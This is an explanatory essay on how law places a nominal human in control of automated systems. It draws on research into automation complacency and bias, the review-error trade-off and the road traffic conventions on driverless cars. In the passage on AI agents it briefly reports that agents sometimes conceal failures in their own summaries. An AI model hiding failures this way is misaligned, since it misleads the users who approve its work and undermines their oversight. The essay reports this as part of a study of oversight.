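# How legal assumptions of a human in control shape where AI oversight gets placed

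## What the law means by a person in control

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can influence what the system does or what results from it. Much of the law that applies to it is older than the systems. Rules on driving, flying, prescribing medicine and trading securities were written when people did these things themselves, so they name a person, such as the driver or the pilot, and give that person both the authority and the blame. Machines now do much of this work, but the rules mostly still name the same person.

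Road traffic shows how a person can be in control in law but not in practice. Two international conventions, of 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it while it is moving. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system, which steers and brakes while the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains the driver. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a finding by the US road safety regulator that in sixteen known instances Autopilot switched itself off less than one second before impact. In that last second, the person at the wheel was the legal driver and the only one driving, but could do almost nothing. Tesla might answer that the driver had a duty to watch all along and had earlier chances to brake. That may well be right, but it concerns the driver's attention over the preceding minutes, and the car handed over control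 only at the end of them.

### Four assumptions and five kinds of rule

A legal rule that puts a person in control may assume any of four things: that the person has the authority to decide, can change the result by acting, has a duty to watch, and will be liable if something goes wrong. In a car of 1949, nobody needed to tell these apart. The person with the right to steer also held the wheel, had to look ahead to stay on the road, and was the obvious person to hold liable. Automation separates the four, so a rule can secure one without the others.

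A front-seat passenger can grab the wheel but has no authority to do so. A guard in front of a wall of screens with no controls has a duty to watch but cannot act on what he sees. The captain of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* had authority and, later, liability. His ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let his helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. In August 2017 the ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. A nominal human is someone the law counts as being in control but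 who seldom can, or seldom does, change the outcome.

Several kinds of legal rule can leave a person in control in name only. The road conventions require every vehicle to have a driver and assign the driver's duties to whoever meets the definition. Aviation law creates a command role. The US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, and courts have consistently upheld it. The regulation gives the pilot both authority and liability, but no extra control over the flight computers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) objects that automation has distributed control of the aircraft while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

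Medicine relies on a required signature. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when software recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it. The doctor can therefore block any prescription, but the signature requirement doesn't specify how long the doctor must spend reviewing the recommendation. In financial markets, the usual requirement is supervision, and a trading firm must have staff watching its algorithms while they run. Because the algorithms act in millionths of a second, a trader can notice a problem and stop it from continuing but cannot judge any individual order before it goes out.

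In the fifth form, human involvement decides whether a law applies at all. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes much medical software from the definition of a medical device if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer then avoids the Food and Drug Administration's slow and expensive approval process. A team at Duke University worked closely with officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its system for warning of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified for the exclusion. Crootof and colleagues point out that the exclusion depends on what the designer intends, not on whether the software needs a person to function. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar threshold. It attaches extra obligations to decisions that have significant effects on someone and are solely automated,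 meaning that they are made without meaningful human involvement.

### Where a check can sit

Most of these rules place the person in control at the moment the machine acts, but people also oversee a system when they design it, approve it for use, monitor its record afterwards, and run the organisation around it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a system in much the same way, into design time, run time and inspection time, and adds that institutions as well as individuals can oversee it. For a self-driving car, the people involved include the engineers who set its tolerance for risk, the employer who tells truck drivers to use the software, and the inspectors who study its crashes. Crootof and colleagues count all of them as people a regulator could reach, and complain that lawmakers tend to see only the one nearest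 the decision.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two kinds of control a person can have at the moment of action, which they call a gate and a switch. With a gate, the process waits until the person acts, as a prescription waits for a signature. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. With a switch, the system carries on by default, and the person can step in to stop or change it. One car may have both if the driver has to confirm each lane change but the car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but someone can still set beforehand how readily the brakes trigger. Baum and Laux treat that as a kind of control too, provided the person can see how the car behaves and later revise the setting.

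A gate can be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Nothing gets past it without a human act, but according to Baum and Laux, someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without exercising judgement is part of the process rather than its overseer. They use this point to compare two EU laws. Article 22 of the GDPR reads naturally as a demand for a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which calls for a switch that somebody is ready and able to use. The AI Act's approach may therefore protect people better, although the two laws differ most in their bare wording, since under official guidance on Article 22 a token gesture already does not count as human involvement.

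### How law puts people in and takes them out

Crootof and colleagues, three US law professors, argue that the law already determines where many people are placed in automated decision systems, often by accident, though it is commonly said that the law has yet to catch up with automated decisions. They use "human in the loop" more loosely than Baum and Laux, to mean anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the person to be any good at the task, because such a requirement would exclude the people whose position they want to criticise.

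Sometimes the law explicitly requires a person in control. Ben Green compiled more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. More often, the law encourages human involvement indirectly. If a doctor who follows a machine's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be held liable than the developer, developers have a reason to build tools that advise doctors rather than diagnose alone. Human involvement can also protect a decision from legal challenge. Teachers in Texas successfully challenged a secret scoring algorithm as a denial of due process, and Crootof and colleagues expect such claims to be harder to win where a human had some part in the outcome.

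Law can also lead organizations to remove people from decisions. No US rule requires a person to approve each stock trade, and because speed earns money, the lack of a rule is enough for firms to leave people out of individual trades. The National Security Agency reportedly minimized human review of surveillance material, reasoning that there was no constitutional "search" if no person looked at it. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned people from a decision altogether, though they thought one was easy to imagine.

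When lawmakers do add a person on purpose, they are liable to fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, the mistake of assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which began with Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control. Machines are fast and consistent but cope badly with unusual cases, which people handle well. But joining the two creates new work and new ways to fail, and the combination can end up as slow as a person and as rigid as a machine. Somebody has to hand control over and somebody has to receive it, information has to get through a display, and the person's own skill fades as the machine does more of the job. People also tend to defer to machines.

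This is a reason not to assume that a person will help, but it doesn't show that people are useless. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations it made without a human were wrong, compared with 44% of those in cases a person had reviewed. The comparison is rough because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, but human review appears to have prevented many false accusations while still letting through far too many.

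Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They want lawmakers to settle what the person is there to do, and they list nine possible roles:

- Corrective: to put right errors, bias, or a result that does not suit the individual case.
- Resilience: to take over or shut things down when the machine fails.
- Justificatory: to give reasons for a decision.
- Dignitary: to spare people the indignity of a judgement by machine alone.
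- Accountability: to answer for the result.
- Stand-in: to show that somebody has done something about automation, whether or not it works.
- Friction: to slow a process down.
- "Warm body": to keep a human in a job.
- Interface: to link the system with the people who use it.

These roles have very different requirements. A friction role needs hardly any ability, because requiring a signature on every share trade would slow trading even if the signatory read nothing. A corrective role needs time, information and the power to change the result. One person often fills several roles, and these can conflict. For example, a rule that keeps doctors in work is bad for patients if the doctors' involvement leads to more injuries. A statute that simply requires a human does not specify which roles the person should fill or which takes priority, so nobody can tell whether the person has succeeded.

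### The moral crumple zone

A person in the accountability role can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, along with the people further away who designed, bought or deployed it.

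Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no gauge that measured the cooling water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators' actions did make things worse, and Elish does not excuse them. But she objects that people seldom apply the phrase "human error" to the designers who left out the gauge, or to the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

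Operators don't always take the blame when a complex machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish attributes the difference to timing and visibility. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time inquiries had traced the fault, and the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' reports of pain. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, public accident with somebody visibly at the controls. Elish bases this account on a few well-known accidents, read largely through American news coverage, and she states explicitly that her subject is cultural blame, not legal liability. Crootof and colleagues extend the idea to law. They argue that as long as liability falls on whoever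 was involved at the moment of failure, designers have an incentive to keep someone there, even someone with no effective means of changing the decision.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, come at the matter from the other side and ask what must be true of a person if their oversight is to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

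- Causal power is the ability to make a difference. A worker beside a factory robot has it if the stop button works; a broken button is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to act well. Someone with a few seconds to make sense of a warning may lack it.
- Self-control is being able to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
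- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist in charge of a university admissions tool could overrule it whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also take moral responsibility to consist of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. The four legal assumptions seem to fall well short of these conditions. A person with the authority to decide may still have a stop button that doesn't work. A duty to watch does not make a person knowledgeable or able to stay alert. Liability can fall on someone who meets none of the conditions, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their notion of responsibility with the law's. Article 14 of the AI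 Act comes closer than most rules because it covers understanding a system, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it, though it barely addresses intentions.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel when one of these conditions is weakened. They had 274 participants watch ten videos from a delivery drone, each leading to an emergency, and gave them up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions. For some participants, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible for that crash than the other participants did, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The single-option group had also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because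 the AI never removed the right answer. Participants could always reject every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Faas and colleagues recruited people online to oversee a simulated drone, and they measured a feeling, which may differ from what a court would decide. Still, the set-up shows how little a bare approval rule requires, because a rule that a human must choose the drone's next move would have treated a participant with six options the same as a participant with one.

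## How well people watch machines that seldom fail

A person can correct a machine's mistake only after noticing it. Most of the legal roles described so far therefore depend on somebody watching equipment that works nearly all the time, and experiments going back to 1950 suggest that people do this badly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left mostly to watch for trouble and take over when it comes, and automation makes both tasks harder.

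### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm has to do it. But somebody must notice when the alarm itself stops working, and a person who has seen it work for months will not be looking. Plant managers used to make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Researchers have since found the same decline in attention among people guarding computer networks, running semi-automated trains and supervising industrial processes.

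Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level in a few smooth steps, while a novice keeps overshooting and correcting. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator has to take over when the plant is already misbehaving, which demands more skill than usual. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have that experience.

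Even a practised operator also needs time to learn what a process is doing before taking it over. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. A driver who gets the steering back from Autopilot less than a second before a crash is an extreme case.

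Supervising a computer's decisions is also difficult because, if a firm installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve the result. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems too strong as a general claim, since some answers are much easier to check than to find, and a supervisor may know something the computer does not. The claim is most plausible when the supervisor has the same information as the computer and less time.

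Her remedies mostly reduce what a person must do at the moment of failure. A process that can stop with little loss should shut down automatically. If a failure leaves several minutes, a person can use them to work out what is happening. If it unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Operators who must still take over need regular periods of manual control or simulator practice. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in. She advised against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

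### Attention goes elsewhere

Bainbridge relied on other people's experiments. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested directly whether steady reliability makes people worse at catching failures. Their participants monitored an automated system in a simulated flight while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence that performance is affected by automation complacency, which means checking a system less because one has come to expect it to work.

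The result for people who had only one task fits poorly with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. It may not contradict her, because an experiment has to include enough failures to measure, whereas a power station may run for months without one. But the result does suggest that something other than fatigue causes people to miss failures. People with several tasks attend to whatever seems to need attention, and a system that has behaved the same way for twenty minutes doesn't seem to need it. This is sensible up to a point, because anyone who checked a reliable machine as often as an unreliable one would neglect other work. A legal duty to watch is therefore harder to fulfil for doctors and pilots, who always have other duties, than for someone who only has to watch.

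### Missed events and wrong prompts

An automated aid can fail by missing a real event or by recommending the wrong action. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without such an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

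Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who had been watching the gauges all along, missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Skitka uses the term for the missed events as well. The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

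Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Anyone who investigated only the failures would see people doing worse with the aid than without it, and would miss the larger number of mistakes it prevented.

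Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps partly because the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction didn't help either, nor did training that told students they must verify. Students whose training covered both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

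Experienced professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits on airline-style automation failures, and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may simply be that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. The study gives little support to the idea that holding people liable makes them watchful, although no experiment can reproduce the prospect of losing a licence. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is a problem for any accident inquiry that relies on their account.

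Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures suggest that training can usefully reduce the bias without eliminating it. Her better-informed students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, but they still followed more than one in three.

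### Doctors and a failing AI

Much of the early work used students and simple warning aids. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a diagnostic AI going wrong. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers set the AI's recommendations to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

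The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have rejected more than half of them and were not simply copying the machine. But only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability when asked afterwards for their impressions, and only 18 said the system had become less reliable when asked directly whether it had changed. Participants could apparently overrule a series of wrong answers without concluding that the system was broken, and a hospital needs someone to reach that conclusion before it can switch the system off.

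Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to keep people from starting with the machine's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block this group got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers were as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but its members gave up sound answers after seeing the recommendation.

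One possible explanation is that participants' ratings of their own confidence fell sooner than their ratings of trust in the AI, though both fell during the experiment. Everyone had been told at the start that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. That figure was out of date, but someone who believed it and kept disagreeing with the AI had good reason to doubt their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively. They also think that forming a view first might still be worth the time because it keeps diagnostic skills in use. They warn that long reliance on accurate AI may erode those skills, citing an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

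The experiment is limited because the AI's accuracy only ever went down, and did so within 40 recordings. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to say how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations alone. The experiment's most useful contribution may be two tests of whether oversight has worked. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than unaided listeners.

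### When review removes more errors than it adds

The first block shows a problem that laws requiring human review tend not to address. A reviewer who can correct a wrong output can also overturn a right one. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and a person reviews them all. The reviewer catches 3 of the 10 errors but also wrongly overrides 0.1% of the 9,990 correct decisions, which creates about 10 new errors. That leaves about 17 errors, compared with 10 if nobody had reviewed the decisions.

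The general condition is easy to derive. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is (1 − *c*) × *e* for the errors that slip through, plus *w* × (1 − *e*) for the ones the reviewer adds. If all errors cost the same, review helps only when

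*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

In the example the left side is 0.0003 and the right side is about 0.001, so review does harm. At the same catch rate, review would help only if the reviewer overrode fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 correct decisions. In general, *c* divided by *w* must be greater than (1 − *e*) divided by *e*. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. At an error rate of 1% the ratio must exceed 99, and at 0.1% it must exceed 999. A reviewer therefore has to be more discriminating when the machine is more accurate, but the experiments on complacency suggest that the reviewer will also be less attentive.

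Errors often differ in how much harm they do. If a machine error that slips through does harm *M* and a wrong override does harm *F*, review is worthwhile when *c* × *e* × *M* > *w* × (1 − *e*) × *F*. In the example the reviewer prevents 3 errors and causes about 10, so *M* has to be more than about 3.3 times *F*. A bank clerk who holds up a genuine payment may cause a day's delay, while a fraudulent payment that gets through may empty someone's account. Review could then be worthwhile even though it increases the total number of mistakes. It would be much harder to justify if a wrong override meant refusing a patient a treatment they needed. Letting the reviewer send a doubtful case for a second look instead of reversing the decision can lower *F*. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which also counts against review.

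The heart-sound experiment fails the simpler test. In the first block, the AI was right about nine recordings in ten, and the participants averaged 8.1. They must have rejected about 9.5% of its correct answers if they never caught its one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same habit more widely, saying that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

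Human review clearly helped in an experiment on knee injuries. Forty clinicians from twenty hospitals looked for torn ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% unaided and 96.4% with the AI. The AI's own accuracy works out at about 91%, so the combination did better than either alone. The clinicians ended up with the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong, and with the wrong one in fewer than 1% of those it got right. This made them about 100 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one. With an AI of that accuracy, review improves on the AI alone if the ratio is above about 10.

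The AI in the knee experiment was about as accurate as the AI in the first block of heart sounds, so something else must explain the difference. The knee clinicians had each patient's history and physical examination. Their screen also showed how much confidence each AI diagnosis deserved, based on the AI's past accuracy, and they had seen examples of its mistakes and successes before starting. The heart-sound participants got only "normal" or "abnormal" from the AI and almost no information about the patient. Any of these factors could have mattered, or reading a scan may be easier than judging a heart murmur by ear. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both tasks.

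Automation bias persisted in the knee experiment. In 132 of the 8,000 aided readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. The AI's correct answer replaced a clinician's mistake in 833 readings, but those 132 switches made up nearly half of the errors that remained. Clinicians who did not specialise in sports injuries gained most from the AI and were also the most easily misled. The AI misled clinicians most often when its stated confidence was lowest, despite the warnings. All twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

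Using existing answers rather than a new test, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the AI had shown no diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead than to help. Clinicians would have been misled 42% less often and would have lost only 3% of the helpful corrections. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation study, suggests that withholding weak predictions improves the joint result when the person is better than the AI, but that showing every prediction is preferable when the AI is better.

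Uncertainty estimates can also determine which cases a person reviews. Suppose the system in the earlier example could pick out 200 doubtful decisions containing 8 of its 10 errors. The same reviewer, looking only at those, would catch between two and three errors and wrongly override almost nothing. About 8 errors would remain instead of 17. The reviewer's catch rate would still be 30%, but errors would be common enough among the reviewed cases for that rate to be useful. However, nobody would look at the other 9,800 decisions, so errors the system made confidently would go unnoticed. Someone would still have to check a random sample of those decisions.

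### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experimenters need errors to study, so they include far more than a working system would produce. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on brain scans from twenty cases, half of which contained at least one false finding from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against generalizing from the figures in a mammography experiment where the AI was simulated and gave a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases. Frequent errors might make participants more suspicious than a doctor whose software has been right all year, in which case the experiments would understate the problem. But planted errors may also be more persuasive than those real software produces, or differ from them in other ways.

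Working conditions could also make professionals better or worse at catching errors than the people in these studies. A professional can ask a colleague, order another test or remember that the same software made the same mistake last month, and none of the participants listening to heart sounds could do that. But they had quiet rooms and could replay each recording as often as they liked, while a doctor on a ward has interruptions and a queue. The direction of the results seems to carry over better than their size. Students and airline pilots have both over-relied on automation in flight simulators, and doctors have done so with medical images. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, likewise found that the quality of decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the system's output. The catch rate in any of these studies is a poor guide to the rate in a particular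 hospital or cockpit. To measure its own rate, an organisation could insert known errors into a sample of cases, where that is safe, and count how many its reviewers find, though Bainbridge's warning about trust would apply if it did this often.

People who use AI agents are among the newest overseers. These agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code or sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's ironies apply especially strongly to these users. An agent typically asks for permission before certain actions, which makes its user what Baum and Laux call a gate. Because the requests are frequent and most are harmless, users stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and exchanges with other programs faster than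 anyone could review them. Reading an agent's own summary instead may not solve the problem, because agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports.

Users respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. They also become less familiar with the code because they did not write it, which makes even simple faults hard to find. Mitchell and colleagues add that, because developers often train AI models on human feedback, careless approvals could lead the next model to produce poor work, a risk that Bainbridge's plants did not have.

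The position paper's evidence on agents comes largely from early studies and users' own accounts, supported by older research on automation. An agent's work is also often easier to check than a nuclear plant's, since a programmer can usually run the code, undo a change or wait until morning to look at it. The paper recommends that developers build in pauses at the most important decisions and help users regain their grasp of what the agent has been doing. The details of these pauses are likely to matter a good deal, since Skitka's students did no better when every instruction came with a reminder to verify. The paper also recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills.

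## The driver required by road treaties and truck rules

A person behind the wheel of a car that nearly always drives itself well has much the same job as the people in those monitoring experiments. Two treaties largely determine whether road law must require someone to do that job. Governments negotiated them when every car needed a person to steer it.

The Convention on Road Traffic signed at Geneva in 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and requires drivers to be able "at all times" to "control their vehicles or guide their animals". A second convention, signed at Vienna in 1968, uses almost the same wording for every moving vehicle. Both bind governments, which are supposed to write matching traffic laws and admit one another's vehicles and drivers. In 2020, 52 states belonged only to the Geneva convention, 34 only to the Vienna one and 47 to both. The Vienna convention now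 has 91 parties, according to the status record for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). The United States and Japan belong only to the Geneva convention.

The control clause requires only that a driver be able to control the vehicle, which is roughly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. It doesn't mention attention or knowledge. In a car that keeps its own lane and distance, a driver can have this ability for hours without using it.

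Governments can amend the Vienna convention much more easily than the Geneva convention. A Vienna amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties reject it within a year. An amendment to the Geneva convention needs the active agreement of two-thirds of the parties, and none has ever passed.

### Three readings of "driver"

Bryant Walker Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), describes three readings of the driver clauses that have emerged at the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that looks after both conventions:

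- Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. Some automated vehicles will have nobody like that, and so will not comply.
- A human who controls the vehicle strategically, by giving it a destination or telling it to stop, is a driver as well. Every automated vehicle can have one.
- The conventions did not contemplate automated driving, so their driver clauses do not apply to it.

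The wording is ambiguous. Guiding a horse has never meant placing its feet, which suggests that a driver can leave the details to something else. But the drafters chose a different and apparently stronger verb for vehicles, which suggests that a driver needs a hand on the wheel.

None of the three readings would secure much oversight. If only a person at the controls counts as the driver, every automated car needs someone in the seat, however rarely that person could catch a mistake. If choosing a destination is enough, a passenger who types in an address and falls asleep satisfies the treaties. If the clauses don't apply at all, the treaties require no human check on the driving.

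Smith expects a government's legal traditions to influence its choice. A civil-law country that has ratified the Vienna convention and copied it into its traffic code is more likely to insist on a human at the controls than a common-law country bound by the Geneva text, which is more likely to accept one of the looser readings. Some participants feared that the treaties would delay the technology, and others that driverless cars would arrive anyway and make the treaties look worthless. If automated driving became common, governments could cite that practice as evidence that it was lawful, which would strengthen the looser readings over time.

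If driverless cars were unlawful until states amended the Vienna clause, they were presumably also unlawful under the nearly identical Geneva clause, which states could not realistically amend. A state that belonged to both conventions might have to argue that the same car had a driver under one treaty and none under the other.

### Two amendments to the Vienna convention

In 2006, before they first dealt with driver assistance, the parties to the Vienna convention added a duty to limit activities other than driving. The language versions differ in how strict this duty is, with "shall minimize" in the English text, "must avoid" in the French and "should avoid" in the Russian. As cars began to help with steering and braking, governments asked whether the person using such a system was still "able to control" the vehicle.

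Under an amendment in force since March 2016, the convention treats "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven" as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet international technical rules or, failing that, if the driver can override them or switch them off. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver needs a switch. The amendment doesn't address whether a driver who has watched the system work for months will notice in time that the switch is needed.

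Eight governments, including France, Russia and Sweden, then proposed a new Article 34 *bis* in 2020 to cover vehicles that do all the driving. The UN circulated it in January 2021 and recorded its acceptance a year later. Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands accepted it in writing. The other parties did not have to, because the amendment would pass unless enough of them objected. It has been in force since July 2022.

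Under the new article, the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic and international technical rules for vehicles, and with domestic law on how vehicles with such systems may operate. An automated driving system is hardware and software that carries out all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

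The explanatory memorandum in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) excludes the systems covered by the 2016 amendment. A car with driver assistance therefore still needs a human driver, even if its lane-keeping improves, because the person is still doing part of the driving.

### What "deemed" achieves

To deem something true is to treat it as true for a legal purpose, whether or not it is. A government can therefore accept the article as a change in the law if it believes a driverless car has no driver, or as confirmation of existing law if it believes the car always had a driver or never needed one. Either way, it doesn't have to concede anything about the Geneva convention, whose wording stays the same. Smith calls this ambiguity deliberate. He thinks it kept the parties together and let them move from arguing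 about whether driverless vehicles were lawful to discussing what would make them reasonably safe.

The article does not make anyone the driver, and the convention does not assign the driver's many other duties, such as giving way at junctions, to the passenger, the software or the company. National law has to assign them. It also has to settle who pays for a crash, whether someone must watch the vehicle remotely, and what a person in the front seat may do during the journey. UNECE's memorandum expressly allows governments to add their own requirements for operation.

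The treaty also does not address the handover from system to driver. The driver requirement counts as satisfied only "while" the system is in use, so the vehicle needs a driver again when the system stops driving. The article sets no minimum warning time. A country could allow a system that returned control two seconds before a hazard, unless its own technical rules or an international regulation prohibited it.

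The article applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets. No government has to admit driverless vehicles just because a neighbour allows them, and a truck that may lawfully run without a driver in one country may need one at the next border. This limits the damage that one country's weak rules can do elsewhere. The treaty sets no standard for how well the system must drive, so safety depends almost entirely on national and technical rules.

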